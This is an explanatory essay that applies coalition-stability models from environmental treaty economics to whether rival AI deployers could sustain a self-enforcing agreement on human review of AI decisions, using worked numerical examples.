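# Small self-enforcing coalitions and penalties on outsiders: can agreements on human oversight of AI hold?

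## What a self-enforcing agreement is, and what it would ask of AI deployers

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of its own interest, because no outside authority can compel it to. Treaties between sovereign states are the usual example. Economists developed much of the theory to study price cartels and pollution treaties, but it is also relevant to AI deployers, meaning the companies, public bodies and states that use AI systems to make real decisions. Ten rival deployers, for example, might consider promising that a person will review every consequential decision their systems make, such as turning down a loan or clearing a brain scan, before it takes effect. Each would save money by dropping the review, and no court can make any of them sign, so it is uncertain whether the promise would last.

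### Why all ten might drop the review

Careful review produces, in part, a public good, which is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they contributed to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of the companies that build the most advanced AI. If they avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, they all keep the public's trust, including any company that took no care. That company would be free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

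The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the fairly ordinary conditions under which the temptation arises. A member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, the member would probably give up more by contributing than it gets back, and its choice hardly alters what the others do. If every member gives in, nobody contributes and the good is never produced.

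Suppose, using invented figures, that the review costs a deployer $4 million a year and that each deployer's review brings $1 million of benefit to each of the ten deployers, including the one that carries it out.

| Other deployers that keep the review | Payoff to a deployer that keeps it | Payoff to a deployer that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$3 million | $0 |
| 4 | $1 million | $4 million |
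| 9 | $6 million | $9 million |

A deployer is $3 million better off without the review, whatever the other nine do. But each deployer gets $6 million if all ten keep the review and nothing if all ten drop it. The gain from cooperation, the total payoff when everyone cooperates minus the total when no one does, is $60 million.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Schelling (1973) defined it in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* by four conditions. Everyone faces the same two options with the same payoffs. Each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Each person also does better the more the others cooperate. Finally, once at least some number *k* of people cooperate, the cooperators do better than if nobody had, although those who stay out do better still. In the invented example, *k* is five because four reviewers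 would only break even.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett uses a version in which each player's payoff is a linear function of *z*, the number of players who cooperate. A player who does not cooperate gets *bz*, and a player who does gets −*c* + *dz*. In the example of the ten deployers, *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 4. If *d* were greater than *b*, other deployers' reviews would be worth more to a deployer that also reviews.

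Schelling took the helmets in the title from ice hockey, where players in 1969 played without helmets because the other players did. One told *Newsweek*, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". The ten deployers have no comparable body that can impose a rule on all of them.

Not every free-rider problem has this structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone might avoid paying for a police force that millions support, yet join a local patrol if there were no police. A hospital might likewise keep a doctor checking its AI's scan readings even if every other hospital stopped, because its own patients would suffer from the errors. No agreement is needed where the private benefit of review exceeds its cost. The hard cases arise when a deployer saves more by dropping the review than it loses from its own mistakes.

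Hila (2026) makes a related argument about individual users of AI in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. In Hila's model, people hand work to AI systems without checking it, each for sensible reasons, and their choices can add up to a prisoner's dilemma that erodes shared standards of knowledge. Companies have different costs and rivals, so the model is only suggestive for them.

### Joining and complying

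A deployer can escape the cost of review by never signing, or by signing and then quietly stopping its reviews. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, treats these as two types of free-rider incentive and observes that most models handle only one. Some models analyze who joins and assume that members comply, while others take the membership as given and analyze whether threats can keep members complying.

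Barrett points out that a norm of international law obliges states to comply with the treaties they have signed, but no norm obliges them to sign any. Chayes and Chayes argued in 1995 that the compliance norm sustains cooperation and that treaties seldom need sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied a year later that states comply so well because they avoid treaties that would require much of them. An oversight agreement could likewise achieve perfect compliance by requiring only reviews that every deployer already carries out.

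Barrett regards joining as a harder problem than compliance, because the worst that a member can do by cheating is to behave as though it had left. So a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving is strong enough to stop them from cheating, and compliance, in Barrett's phrase, "comes free of charge". But this result depends on the model's assumption that everyone can see what everyone else does. Rivals can see whether a deployer has signed, but they can't easily see whether its reviewers read the cases or just click "approve". An agreement on human oversight therefore has to address compliance separately, with some means of inspection, before Barrett's argument applies.

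### The test of stability

A coalition (the group of members) is stable when it passes two checks. When there are *k* members, a member earns *M*(*k*) and an outsider, a party that could have joined but has not, earns *O*(*k*).

- Internal stability: *M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1). No member would earn more by leaving.
- External stability: *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1). No outsider would earn more by joining.

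The numbers in brackets matter because a member thinking of leaving should compare its current position with what it would get as an outsider after it left, not with what outsiders get today. Its departure would leave the coalition one member smaller, and the remaining members might then behave differently.

The test comes from a paper on price cartels, *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). In its model, some firms in an industry of identical firms form a cartel and set the price. The other firms take that price as given and sell as much as they want. Cartel firms hold back output to keep the price up, so outsiders sell more than cartel firms at the same price and earn higher profits. The economist George Stigler had already remarked in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except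 participation".

D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that a cartel can hold together despite the temptation to leave. When a firm leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price falls, so the firm earns an outsider's profit at the new, lower price. This may be less than it earned as a member, depending on how much the price falls. In an industry of countless tiny firms, one departure doesn't change the price, so each member gains by leaving.

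They also showed how to find a stable size. The search starts with a cartel of one firm and adds outsiders one at a time, as long as the next one would gain by joining. It ends when no outsider would gain or none is left, and the cartel at that point passes both checks.

Around 1990 economists began applying the test to environmental treaties. A chapter by the UN food agency FAO traces this use to work by Barrett from that year and notes that the test suits international law, in which sovereign states accept no third-party enforcer. The usual model has two stages. Countries first decide whether to join. Then the members choose their pollution levels jointly, as if they were a single country, while each outsider chooses its own level in its own interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) still builds on the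 same two conditions.

Whether a coalition is stable depends largely on what a departing member expects the others to do. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, assume that the rest stay together. Other economists assume that a single departure dissolves the agreement, which makes a coalition stable whenever it is profitable, meaning that each member does at least as well as it would with no agreement. Finus objects that theories with such a strong built-in punishment do little to explain why real environmental cooperation has gone so badly. For the ten deployers, the issue is whether nine would keep reviewing after the tenth left, and a judge should want a reason for the answer rather than just an assumption.

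Most of the tools for judging the deployers' promise come from three lines of work on treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce and examines how far they improve on no cooperation. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) studies which coalitions of countries hold together and whether payments could bring in more countries. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that countries in a climate agreement put a tariff on imports from countries outside it.

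### What a human-oversight agreement would contain

A human-oversight agreement is an agreement among deployers, or their governments, to keep people able to review, stop and overrule AI decisions of a stated kind. The text needs a list or a threshold to define which decisions it covers, because deployers who each use their own definition of a consequential decision have not agreed on anything.

The agreement would mainly require deployers to have decisions reviewed before they take effect, by staff who are able to judge them and have the power to stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs, its workings or its setting create risks. The paper separates several layers of oversight. If an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist who corrects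 its report on a particular patient is overseeing it in real time. A designer who watches the tool's accuracy across many patients, and retrains it when it drifts, is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer may step in to enforce rules and contracts. The ten deployers' promise concerns real-time oversight, which is likely to be a costly layer because the work grows with the number of decisions.

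Human oversight is also easy to fake. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a human reviewer can end up approving outputs automatically when the machine supplies the framing, the options and the default answer. The reviewer needs the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the output. Sterz and co-authors, quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), set a stricter standard, under which an overseer is effective only with causal power (the ability to change what the system does), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control, and the intention to do the job properly.

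An agreement could turn some of this into terms that an inspector can check, such as minimum time per case, qualifications, caseloads, and a rule that nobody suffers for overruling the machine, though intentions are harder to write down. Each of these terms costs money, so the clauses that make oversight real also make staying outside the agreement attractive.

Promising human oversight would be a mistake for some decisions. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes cannot oversee a system at all, and that overseers can add their own errors and biases. Members would then pay for oversight that gives only an illusion of control. A sensible agreement covers only the decisions that a competent person can improve.

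### Who would sign, and who else would benefit

The parties could be companies, but Barrett cautions that the theory of treaties does not transfer directly to them, because where cooperation between firms is legal, they can write a contract that courts will enforce. Ten companies in one country could therefore leave compliance largely to the courts, though joining would remain voluntary. Where competition law forbids the cooperation, companies may not even be able to negotiate openly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that without outside enforcement, companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards, even if they want to.

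Alternatively, states could sign on behalf of deployers. A government can impose a duty of review on every deployer in its territory. The EU AI Act, for example, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Such a law solves the problem within a country, but countries still have to agree with each other. Nordhaus stresses that states join agreements only by consent, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that countries benefit when other nations restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantage.

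In either case only some of the benefits are shared. The deployer that pays for the review gets most of the benefit from fewer wrongful refusals, fewer lawsuits and better records, so it has those reasons to review with or without an agreement. Everybody benefits from public trust and from avoiding an industry-wide scandal. Outsiders may also gain in a way more typical of cartels than of climate agreements. If review makes members slower or more expensive, an outsider can offer faster or cheaper service and take their customers.

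### The questions to answer

A judge of the ten deployers' promise, or of a treaty between their governments, would have to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. How many members would stay if nothing happened to those who left?
2. Could anything short of a penalty enlarge that number?
3. What do AI deployers actually gain and lose by joining?
4. How large would a penalty on outsiders have to be to change their decision?
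5. Would the members carry out the penalty when the time came, and does the law allow it?
6. How could an agreement grow from a few founders to full membership?
7. Have real treaties, and people in experiments, behaved as the theory predicts?
8. Which penalty could members use in AI, where much of the product crosses borders as software?
9. Do the AI agreements now proposed contain what the earlier answers call for?

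## Calculating how many members would stay without penalties

If deployers can leave without penalty, the number that stay depends on what review costs and how much each deployer's review is worth to the others. The linear model in Barrett's 1998 paper can be used to calculate that number. As before, when *z* deployers review, a deployer receives *bz* if it doesn't review and −*c* + *dz* if it does. For illustration, suppose there are ten deployers (*N* = 10), review costs each deployer that does it $4 million a year (*c* = 4), and each deployer's review is worth $1 million a year to every deployer (*b* = *d* = 1).

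### Solving the model from the last step back

Barrett divides the game into three stages. First, each deployer decides whether to sign. The members then decide together whether to review, choosing the option that gives them the highest joint payoff. Finally, each outsider decides for itself whether to review. Barrett assumes that members do what they agreed to do, so a deployer can free-ride only by staying out.

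It is easiest to begin with the outsiders. They don't review, since each is $3 million better off without it whatever the members do.

Each member gets −*c* + *dk* if all *k* of them review, and nothing if none of them does. They are therefore better off reviewing when *k* is greater than *c*/*d*, which is 4 in the example. Five members would review. Four would only break even, and in Barrett's model a coalition that would only break even doesn't review, even if its members have signed an agreement.

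Every deployer can calculate the stable size, *k*\*, before deciding whether to sign. It is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, so here *k*\* is five. The table shows what a member would get by leaving and what an outsider would get by joining, at different coalition sizes.

| Members | Payoff to a member | If it left | Payoff to an outsider | If it joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
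| 5 | $1 million | $0 | $5 million | $2 million |
| 6 | $2 million | $5 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| 10 | $6 million | $9 million | – | – |

With five members, no deployer would leave or join. If one left, the other four would stop reviewing because they would no longer profit from it, and the deployer that left would lose the $1 million it was earning. A sixth member would pay $4 million to gain $1 million, since the other five would review with or without it.

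The same reasoning works for any values that fit the prisoner's dilemma. If one of *k*\* members leaves, the number remaining is no longer above *c*/*d*, so the rest stop cooperating and the leaver gets nothing. By staying, it would have got −*c* + *dk*\*, which is more than zero. An outsider would gain by joining only if −*c* + *d*(*k*\* + 1) were greater than *bk*\*, which can't happen in a prisoner's dilemma because not cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

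Coalitions of more than five lose members because they can do without any one of them. If one of six deployers leaves, the other five still find review worthwhile, so the leaver gets $5 million instead of $2 million. A member of a coalition of ten would also gain by leaving. Five is the only size at which every member knows that its own departure would end the reviews. It is also Schelling's minimum number of cooperators.

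In the base case, members of a coalition of four earn exactly what they would without an agreement, so the stable size depends on whether a coalition that breaks even cooperates. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) uses an equivalent model but assumes that it does, which gives a stable size of four rather than five. If review cost $3.9 million, both rules would give four, and at $4.1 million, both would give five. Nobody will know the cost of real oversight that precisely, so a judge shouldn't give much weight to a difference of one member.

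The model also doesn't determine which five deployers sign. Members earn $1 million each and outsiders $5 million, so every deployer would rather stay out while five others sign. Barrett points out that the decision to sign is therefore a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. If the deployers had to choose in turn, the first five would refuse and the last five would have to join. A deployer that could commit early and publicly to staying out would benefit from doing so.

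### How the size changes with the value of review

The next table keeps the cost at $4 million and changes what each review is worth to each deployer, with *b* and *d* always equal.

| Value of a review to each deployer | *c*/*d* | Stable size | Gain from cooperation | Gain achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 1.33 | 2 | $260 million | $52 million | 20% |
| $1 million | 4 | 5 | $60 million | $30 million | 50% |
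| $0.45 million | 8.89 | 9 | $5 million | $4.5 million | 90% |

The gain from cooperation is *N*(−*c* + *dN*), which is ten times the payoff to each deployer when all ten review. Each review costs *c* and brings *d* to each of the *N* deployers, so every review adds the same amount to the total, and the share of the gain achieved is *k*\*/*N*.

When a review is worth $3 million to each deployer, two reviewers are enough for each to cover its own cost, and the other eight can stay out. When a review is worth only $450,000, nine must review before any of them covers its cost, so the arrangement ends if any of the nine leaves. But each of the nine earns only $50,000 a year from the agreement, while the one outsider earns $4.05 million.

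Barrett gives a more extreme case with *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149. All 150 countries would cooperate, each bearing a cost of 149 for a net gain of 1. If the cost were 4, they could gain 21,900 in total rather than 150, but only five would take part.

### What the small-coalition paradox does and doesn't say

Barrett concludes that countries can sustain the least cooperation when they would gain the most from it, which is the small-coalition paradox. A higher *d* raises the gain from cooperation but lowers the stable coalition size, and a higher *c* does the opposite.

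The stable size depends on the ratio *c*/*d*, not on how much money is at stake, so the gain from cooperation alone doesn't show whether the coalition would be large or small. If review cost $40 million and each review brought $10 million to every deployer, the gain would be $600 million instead of $60 million, but the stable size would still be five.

For a given number of deployers, the stable size depends on the gain from cooperation relative to its cost. Let *g* be the gain from cooperation divided by the total cost when everyone reviews. Then *c*/*d* equals *N*/(1 + *g*), so the stable size is the smallest whole number above *N*/(1 + *g*). In the table's three cases *g* is 6.5, 1.5 and 0.125, which gives two, five and nine members. Coalitions are therefore small when cooperation would return a lot for each dollar spent on it. Multiplying both cost and benefit by ten leaves *g* and the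 stable size unchanged.

With more deployers, a stable agreement also achieves a smaller share of the possible gain. With 20 deployers and the base-case cost and benefit, the gain from full cooperation would be $320 million, but the stable size would still be five members, so the agreement would achieve only a quarter of that gain.

Cheaper review can lower the deployers' total payoff. Suppose a better interface for reviewers cut the cost of a review from $4.5 million to $1.5 million, while each review was still worth $1 million to each deployer. The stable size would drop from five to two, because two members would now be enough for each to gain from reviewing. The total payoff would drop from $27.5 million to $17 million, even though full cooperation would be worth much more than before. Karp and Simon describe the relation between cost and total payoff as saw-toothed. A small saving that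 doesn't change the number of members raises the total, because members pay less and outsiders get as much as before, but a saving that lets one member leave can lower it.

If the cost fell below $1 million, the problem would disappear, because each deployer would review for its own benefit. An agreement might therefore add little either because cooperation is hardly worth its cost, as when a review is worth $450,000 to each deployer, or because the parties are willing to act without one. Barrett puts protecting the ozone layer in the second category, since a ban on the harmful chemicals was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted one even if no other country had followed.

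### When members also choose how much to do

The linear model gives deployers a yes-or-no choice, but most treaties also have to settle how much each member will do. Barrett's 1994 article has two models of this. The first determines the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behavior of outsiders together. In the second, countries play the same game repeatedly, and members must have no reason to renegotiate after a breach. In both models, a treaty can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

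*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), an FAO report, sets out the first approach with a worked example. Ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each country's benefit rises in proportion to the total cut by all ten, while its cost rises with the square of its own cut, so cutting twice as much costs four times as much. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Coalition members count the benefit to one another as well as to themselves, so two members cut 80 units each, three cut 120 each, and all ten would cut 400 each.

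| Members | Abatement by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The stable coalition size is three. A country outside a coalition of two gets 4,600 whether it stays out or joins, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A country outside a coalition of three gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth member. The treaty raises the total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200. That increase is about 12 percent of the gain that all ten countries could have had.

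The coalition stops growing because each new member increases how much all the others should abate. When a fourth country joins, the members must take its benefit into account too, so the right level of abatement rises for each of them, and the cost rises faster. A member's cost is 1,800 in a coalition of three, 3,200 in a coalition of four and 20,000 in a coalition of ten, while an outsider's cost is always 200.

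A member that leaves saves most of this cost but also loses benefits, because the remaining members cut back once they no longer consider its interests. With three members, the two effects cancel out, because a leaver saves 1,600 in costs and loses 1,600 in benefits. With four members, it saves 3,000 and loses 2,400, and with ten, it saves 19,800 and loses 7,200.

A member that leaves a coalition of *k* saves 200(*k*² − 1) and loses 800(*k* − 1). Because *k*² − 1 equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1), the saving is larger whenever *k* + 1 is greater than 4, which means whenever the coalition has more than three members. Changing the value of abatement or its cost multiplies the saving and the loss by the same factor, so the limit stays at three. In the linear model, by contrast, raising the cost relative to the benefit enlarges the coalition.

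The two models differ in what happens after a departure. If one of five members leaves the linear coalition, all review stops and the leaver loses heavily. If one leaves the quadratic coalition, the other four still abate 160 units each, down from 200. For the ten deployers, a judge can therefore ask what the remaining members would do if one left. If they would drop human review altogether, a coalition of five might hold together. If they would only reduce it, for instance by spending less time on each case, the quadratic example suggests a coalition of three at most.

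The terms of the agreement matter for the same reason. Under a fixed promise to review certain decisions, each member has the same obligation however many sign. Members could instead jointly set the time spent on each case. If costs and benefits then had the same shape as in Barrett's example, deployers that would each spend one minute per case on their own would agree on three minutes in a group of three and ten in a group of ten. Ten minutes would cost each of them a hundred times as much as one minute.

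### The results of Carraro and Siniscalco, and of Nordhaus

In their 1991 paper, Carraro and Siniscalco studied the same kind of bargain, in which countries negotiate over emissions that cross borders. They found coalitions that were both profitable and stable, but only a small number of countries joined them. In the journal version, published in 1993, they reported that stable coalitions tend to involve a fraction of the negotiating countries, and that payments to outsiders can enlarge these coalitions if some countries commit themselves to cooperate.

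This was partly good news, because earlier writers had treated the shared environment as a prisoner's dilemma that led inevitably to ruin. Carraro and Siniscalco, who recall that view in their 1997 review, instead found a game of chicken, like the one in Barrett's linear model, in which some countries cooperate and others free-ride.

The 1991 paper also identified exceptions. Large coalitions can be stable when countries' environments affect each other little, or when the damage from a country's own emissions is nearly independent of the damage from emissions that arrive from abroad. The second condition matters because if cleaner air from abroad makes an outsider's own pollution less harmful, the outsider has a reason to pollute more, which offsets some of the members' cuts. According to the 1997 review, the strength of this response is crucial to how many countries sign.

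Nordhaus, who coined the name "small coalition paradox", found a similar result for carbon prices. In his model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and damage is proportional to global emissions. If all countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. Their size doesn't depend on how many countries there are, how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does, or how large the economies are.

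Nordhaus then considers ten identical countries. A country acting alone sets a carbon price that reflects only its own damage, which is a tenth of the world's, so its price is a tenth of the efficient level. Two countries that form a coalition count the damage to both, so each doubles its price. Nordhaus allows several coalitions to form at once and settles ties in favor of the smaller size, so the ten countries form five pairs. The average carbon price is then a fifth of the efficient level.

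A coalition of all ten countries would charge the full price. If one country left, it could go back to charging a tenth of that price, while the other nine would still charge nine tenths. Each additional member widens the gap between the price the coalition requires and the price a country would choose for itself, so leaving becomes more tempting.

### How far the result can be trusted

The stable size is commonly two or three, but it depends on the benefits and costs assumed. Grabisch and colleagues, reviewing the literature in 2026, give two or three as the typical result of the founding papers and add that later work found a maximum of four members when benefits and costs are both quadratic. Barrett's FAO report compares four versions of the model. The stable size is three with the benefits and costs of the worked example, and two with a different cost curve. If benefits level off as total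 abatement grows and each unit of abatement costs the same, no coalition is stable. If benefits level off and costs are quadratic, the stable size can be anything from zero to all *N* countries, depending on the numbers. In that version, when there are many countries, a large coalition forms only if cooperation would achieve very little.

For a long time, the evidence that large coalitions go with small gains came mainly from simulations. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) gave a full analytical proof in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, thirty years after Barrett's article. The proof establishes the result for that model, but it can't show that a given real-world problem has the same structure.

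The size of a stable coalition depends partly on the order in which countries act. In Barrett's 1994 model, members set their abatement before outsiders do, while in Carraro and Siniscalco's, all countries choose at once. *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021) shows that moving first produces larger stable coalitions if outsiders abate less when members abate more. Members can then abate a little less and leave outsiders to make up part of the difference, which makes membership less of a burden. But the paradox remains, because the larger coalitions still form only where there is little to gain.

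*Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, argues that the paradox is less puzzling than its name suggests. In its model, countries choose their emissions and their abatement separately. Large coalitions can form when abatement is cheap, but then countries would abate almost as much without a treaty. When abatement is expensive, large coalitions could form only if damage were so high that members' net emissions fell below zero, which the paper rules out as impossible.

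Karp and Simon object that economists had drawn a general conclusion from a few convenient cost curves. In all of those curves, the cost of one more unit of abatement rises at a constant or increasing rate. This property limits stable coalitions to three members or fewer if benefits are linear and each country would abate at least a little alone. Without this property, a coalition of any size can be stable, even when the potential gain is large.

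They divide the decision to join into two steps. The newcomer first raises its effort to the level of the existing members, which costs it more than it gets back. Then all the members, including the newcomer, raise their effort further because the group has grown, and the newcomer gains more from this than its share of the extra cost. It joins if its gain in the second step exceeds its loss in the first. In the base case of the linear model, the fifth deployer loses nothing in the first step, because the other four aren't reviewing, and gains $1 million in the second. The sixth loses $3 million in the first step and gains nothing in the second, because the other five are already reviewing everything.

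A large coalition therefore needs members that respond strongly to each newcomer. Karp and Simon show that this can happen when a country can choose between technologies, because the cost of an extra unit may climb steeply and then level off as the country switches to another method. Human review could conceivably have such a cost curve, for example if a deployer could extend a well-designed review system to many more cases at little extra cost per case. Until someone shows this with real costs, Karp and Simon's result is a reason not to rule out a large oversight agreement, but not a reason to expect one.

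All these models also assume that free-riding is the obstacle to cooperation. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) examines that assumption. If countries count only the damage within their own borders, a country with a large population should set a higher carbon price than a small one, because more of the damage falls on its own people. In the paper's model, the price is proportional to population when countries act alone, and a coalition among countries that differ only in population has at most two members, typically the two largest. The study did not find this pattern in carbon prices from 2020 after controlling for income per person, expected climate damage and other factors.

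Their test concerns the prices countries set, not the number that sign treaties, so it doesn't refute the stable sizes calculated above. But it gives less reason to treat weak climate policy as proof of free-riding. Schmidt and colleagues list other possible causes, including lobbying, lack of public support and the fear of losing business to foreign competitors. That fear might also lead a deployer to refuse to sign an oversight agreement, even if it had no wish to free-ride. Its loss from signing would then depend on how many customers it expected to lose to faster or cheaper rivals, which the linear model leaves out.

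## Checking what could enlarge the coalition without penalties

The calculation that left five deployers inside the agreement and five outside assumes that they decide once, that no money changes hands, that all ten are alike, and that costs follow a simple formula. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions in search of larger coalitions. Several of the changes can, in theory, keep all ten deployers in the agreement, but each requires something that real deployers may not have.

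### Playing the game every year

Deployers decide each year whether to keep the review, so they can respond when one of them stops. Suppose all ten agree to review, and to stop for good if anyone ever stops, a strategy game theorists call Grim. A deployer that dropped the review would get $9 million in the first year instead of $6 million, and nothing after that. It would gain by stopping only if it valued a dollar next year at less than 33 cents today.

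Results that economists call folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation this way in a group of any size. The ten countries in Barrett's FAO report would each have to value a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today, and the threshold would be the same for 200 countries.

Barrett replies that nobody would carry out the threat. After a breach, deployers following Grim would get nothing, year after year, although they would be free to meet, start afresh and get $6 million each. A deployer tempted to cheat would expect this and so wouldn't fear the punishment. Barrett therefore requires a threat to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the punishers, as a group, would still want to carry it out after a breach.

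A milder strategy, Getting-Even, comes closer to meeting this requirement. Each player cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other player. If one deployer skips the review for a year, it must review the next year while the other nine skip theirs, and then all ten resume. Getting-Even resembles Tit-for-Tat, in which players copy each other's last move, but its punishment is more proportionate. If one of two players cheated for twenty years and then cooperated, a partner using Tit-for-Tat would forgive it almost at once, while a partner using Getting-Even would defect for twenty years first.

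Getting-Even is harsh enough to deter a breach. The cheat gets $9 million in the first year and loses $3 million in the second, for a total of $6 million, while an honest member gets $12 million over the two years. But the other nine members would do better to forgive the cheat than to punish it. Only the cheat reviews during the punishment year, so each of the nine gets $1 million instead of the $6 million they would get by forgiving.

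The members of a larger group lose more by suspending cooperation to punish one of them. In general, each punisher gets *b* by punishing and −*c* + *dN* by forgiving, so the group will punish only if *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*. In the running example the limit is five. In a group of five, each punisher gets $1 million either way, but in a group of six it would get $2 million by forgiving and only $1 million by punishing. Repetition therefore gives the same limit as the one-off game.

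In the FAO report, Barrett had already found such a ceiling for countries whose benefits level off as total abatement grows. The next table gives the largest number of very patient countries that could sustain full cooperation. The gain is an index that holds the number of countries fixed.

| Cost of a unit of abatement | Index of the gain from cooperation | Largest number of countries |
|---|---|---|
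| 0.99 | 0.49 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 88 |
| 0.65 | 0.21 | 102 |

Cheaper abatement lowers the gain here because countries would do more of it without a treaty. But the size of the gain alone doesn't determine the ceiling. If benefits and costs both double, the gain doubles to 0.98 and the ceiling stays at 67. In another of Barrett's cases, the gain is 49, a hundred times the original, and the ceiling is still 67. As in the linear model, the scale of the payoffs makes no difference. The calculation covers only full cooperation, so it doesn't show what 68 countries would do.

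An obvious fix is to have only some members punish the cheat. If four of the nine stop reviewing for a year while the cheat and the other five carry on, the cheat gets $2 million that year. Its two-year total is then $11 million instead of $12 million, which is enough to deter a patient deployer. The four punishers get $6 million each, the same as if they forgave the cheat, but the five that keep reviewing get $2 million each instead of $6 million.

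Barrett rejects this repair because the members that suffer would want to renegotiate. Payments among the nine would not help either. The nine would get $34 million in total by punishing and $54 million by forgiving, so the five could pay the four to forgive the breach.

Other economists accept a weaker test, under which a punishment fails only if everyone would gain by dropping it. The four punishers would gain nothing by forgiving, so their punishment passes. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that sufficiently patient countries can always sustain an efficient agreement that passes this test, even when each country chooses how much to abate. The choice between the two tests depends on whether the injured members could compensate the punishers for dropping the punishment, as ten companies or governments that already talk to one another probably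 could.

Stopping human review is also a poor way to punish. The punishers would have to stop checking loan refusals and brain scans, so much of the harm would fall on borrowers and patients. Where the law requires the review, they couldn't stop it.

### Starting again after a failure

Renegotiation can also help a large agreement last. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model countries that cannot commit for more than one period and use neither payments nor sanctions. In each period, any country can end the existing agreement and reopen talks. A new agreement then forms, and nobody knows in advance who its members will be.

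In the running example, a member of a group of five gets $1 million. If new talks produced another group of five at random, each deployer would have an even chance of getting $1 million as a member or $5 million as an outsider, an average of $3 million. So a member would reopen the talks. A member of a group of eight gets $4 million and would keep the agreement if it expected new talks to produce only five members. But if it expected another group of eight, its average payoff would be $4.8 million, and it would reopen the talks in the hope of being one of the two outsiders.

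A large agreement therefore lasts only if its members believe that success is possible but hard to repeat, which Karp and Sakamoto call sober optimism. They must also be patient, because a deployer that refused to become the eighth member could free-ride on the other seven until the talks reopened. The model allows many beliefs and doesn't predict which ones the parties will hold, but it gives a judge a reason not to treat one or two small, short-lived oversight agreements as proof that a larger one must fail.

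### Paying outsiders to join

Each review costs $4 million and brings the ten deployers $10 million in total, so members could afford to pay outsiders to join. The sixth deployer would lose $3 million a year by joining, while its review would bring $1 million to each of the five founders. If each founder paid it $600,000, the sixth deployer would lose nothing and each founder would net $1.4 million instead of $1 million.

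But the enlargement removes the founders' reason to stay, because a group of six can do without any one of them and a founder that left would get $5 million. The payments that Carraro and Siniscalco studied, which members finance out of their own gains, therefore require some form of commitment. If the five founders could bind themselves to stay, they could pay the other five $3 million each, and all ten would review. The founders would get $3 million each and the late joiners $9 million each, so every deployer would still prefer to let others be the founders.

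Without commitment, no division of the money can hold ten identical deployers together. Each could get $9 million by leaving while the other nine kept reviewing, so the agreement would have to pay its members $90 million in total, but it produces only $60 million. It therefore fails the test that Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, call potential internal stability, which requires the members' total payoff to at least equal the sum of what each could get by leaving alone. Nordhaus makes a related argument against payments, that bargaining over shares destabilizes a coalition.

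Companies could bind the founders with a contract where that is legal, but governments would have to rely on domestic laws that their successors could repeal.

The economists Chander and Tulkens were far more hopeful. Their treaty gives each country what it would have had with no agreement, plus a share of the gain. As Finus and McGinty explain, the usual version gives larger shares to countries that suffer more from an extra unit of pollution. No country or group of countries could do better by signing its own partial treaty. For example, ten identical deployers would get $6 million each under the full treaty, but eight that broke away would get only $4 million each.

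Some economists, including Chander and Tulkens, assume that one departure dissolves the agreement, so a deployer that left would get nothing instead of $9 million. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, traces the dispute with Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco to two notions of group stability. Barrett's objection to Grim applies to this assumption too, because after one departure the other nine deployers would still get $5 million each by reviewing, and they would give up $45 million a year by dissolving the agreement.

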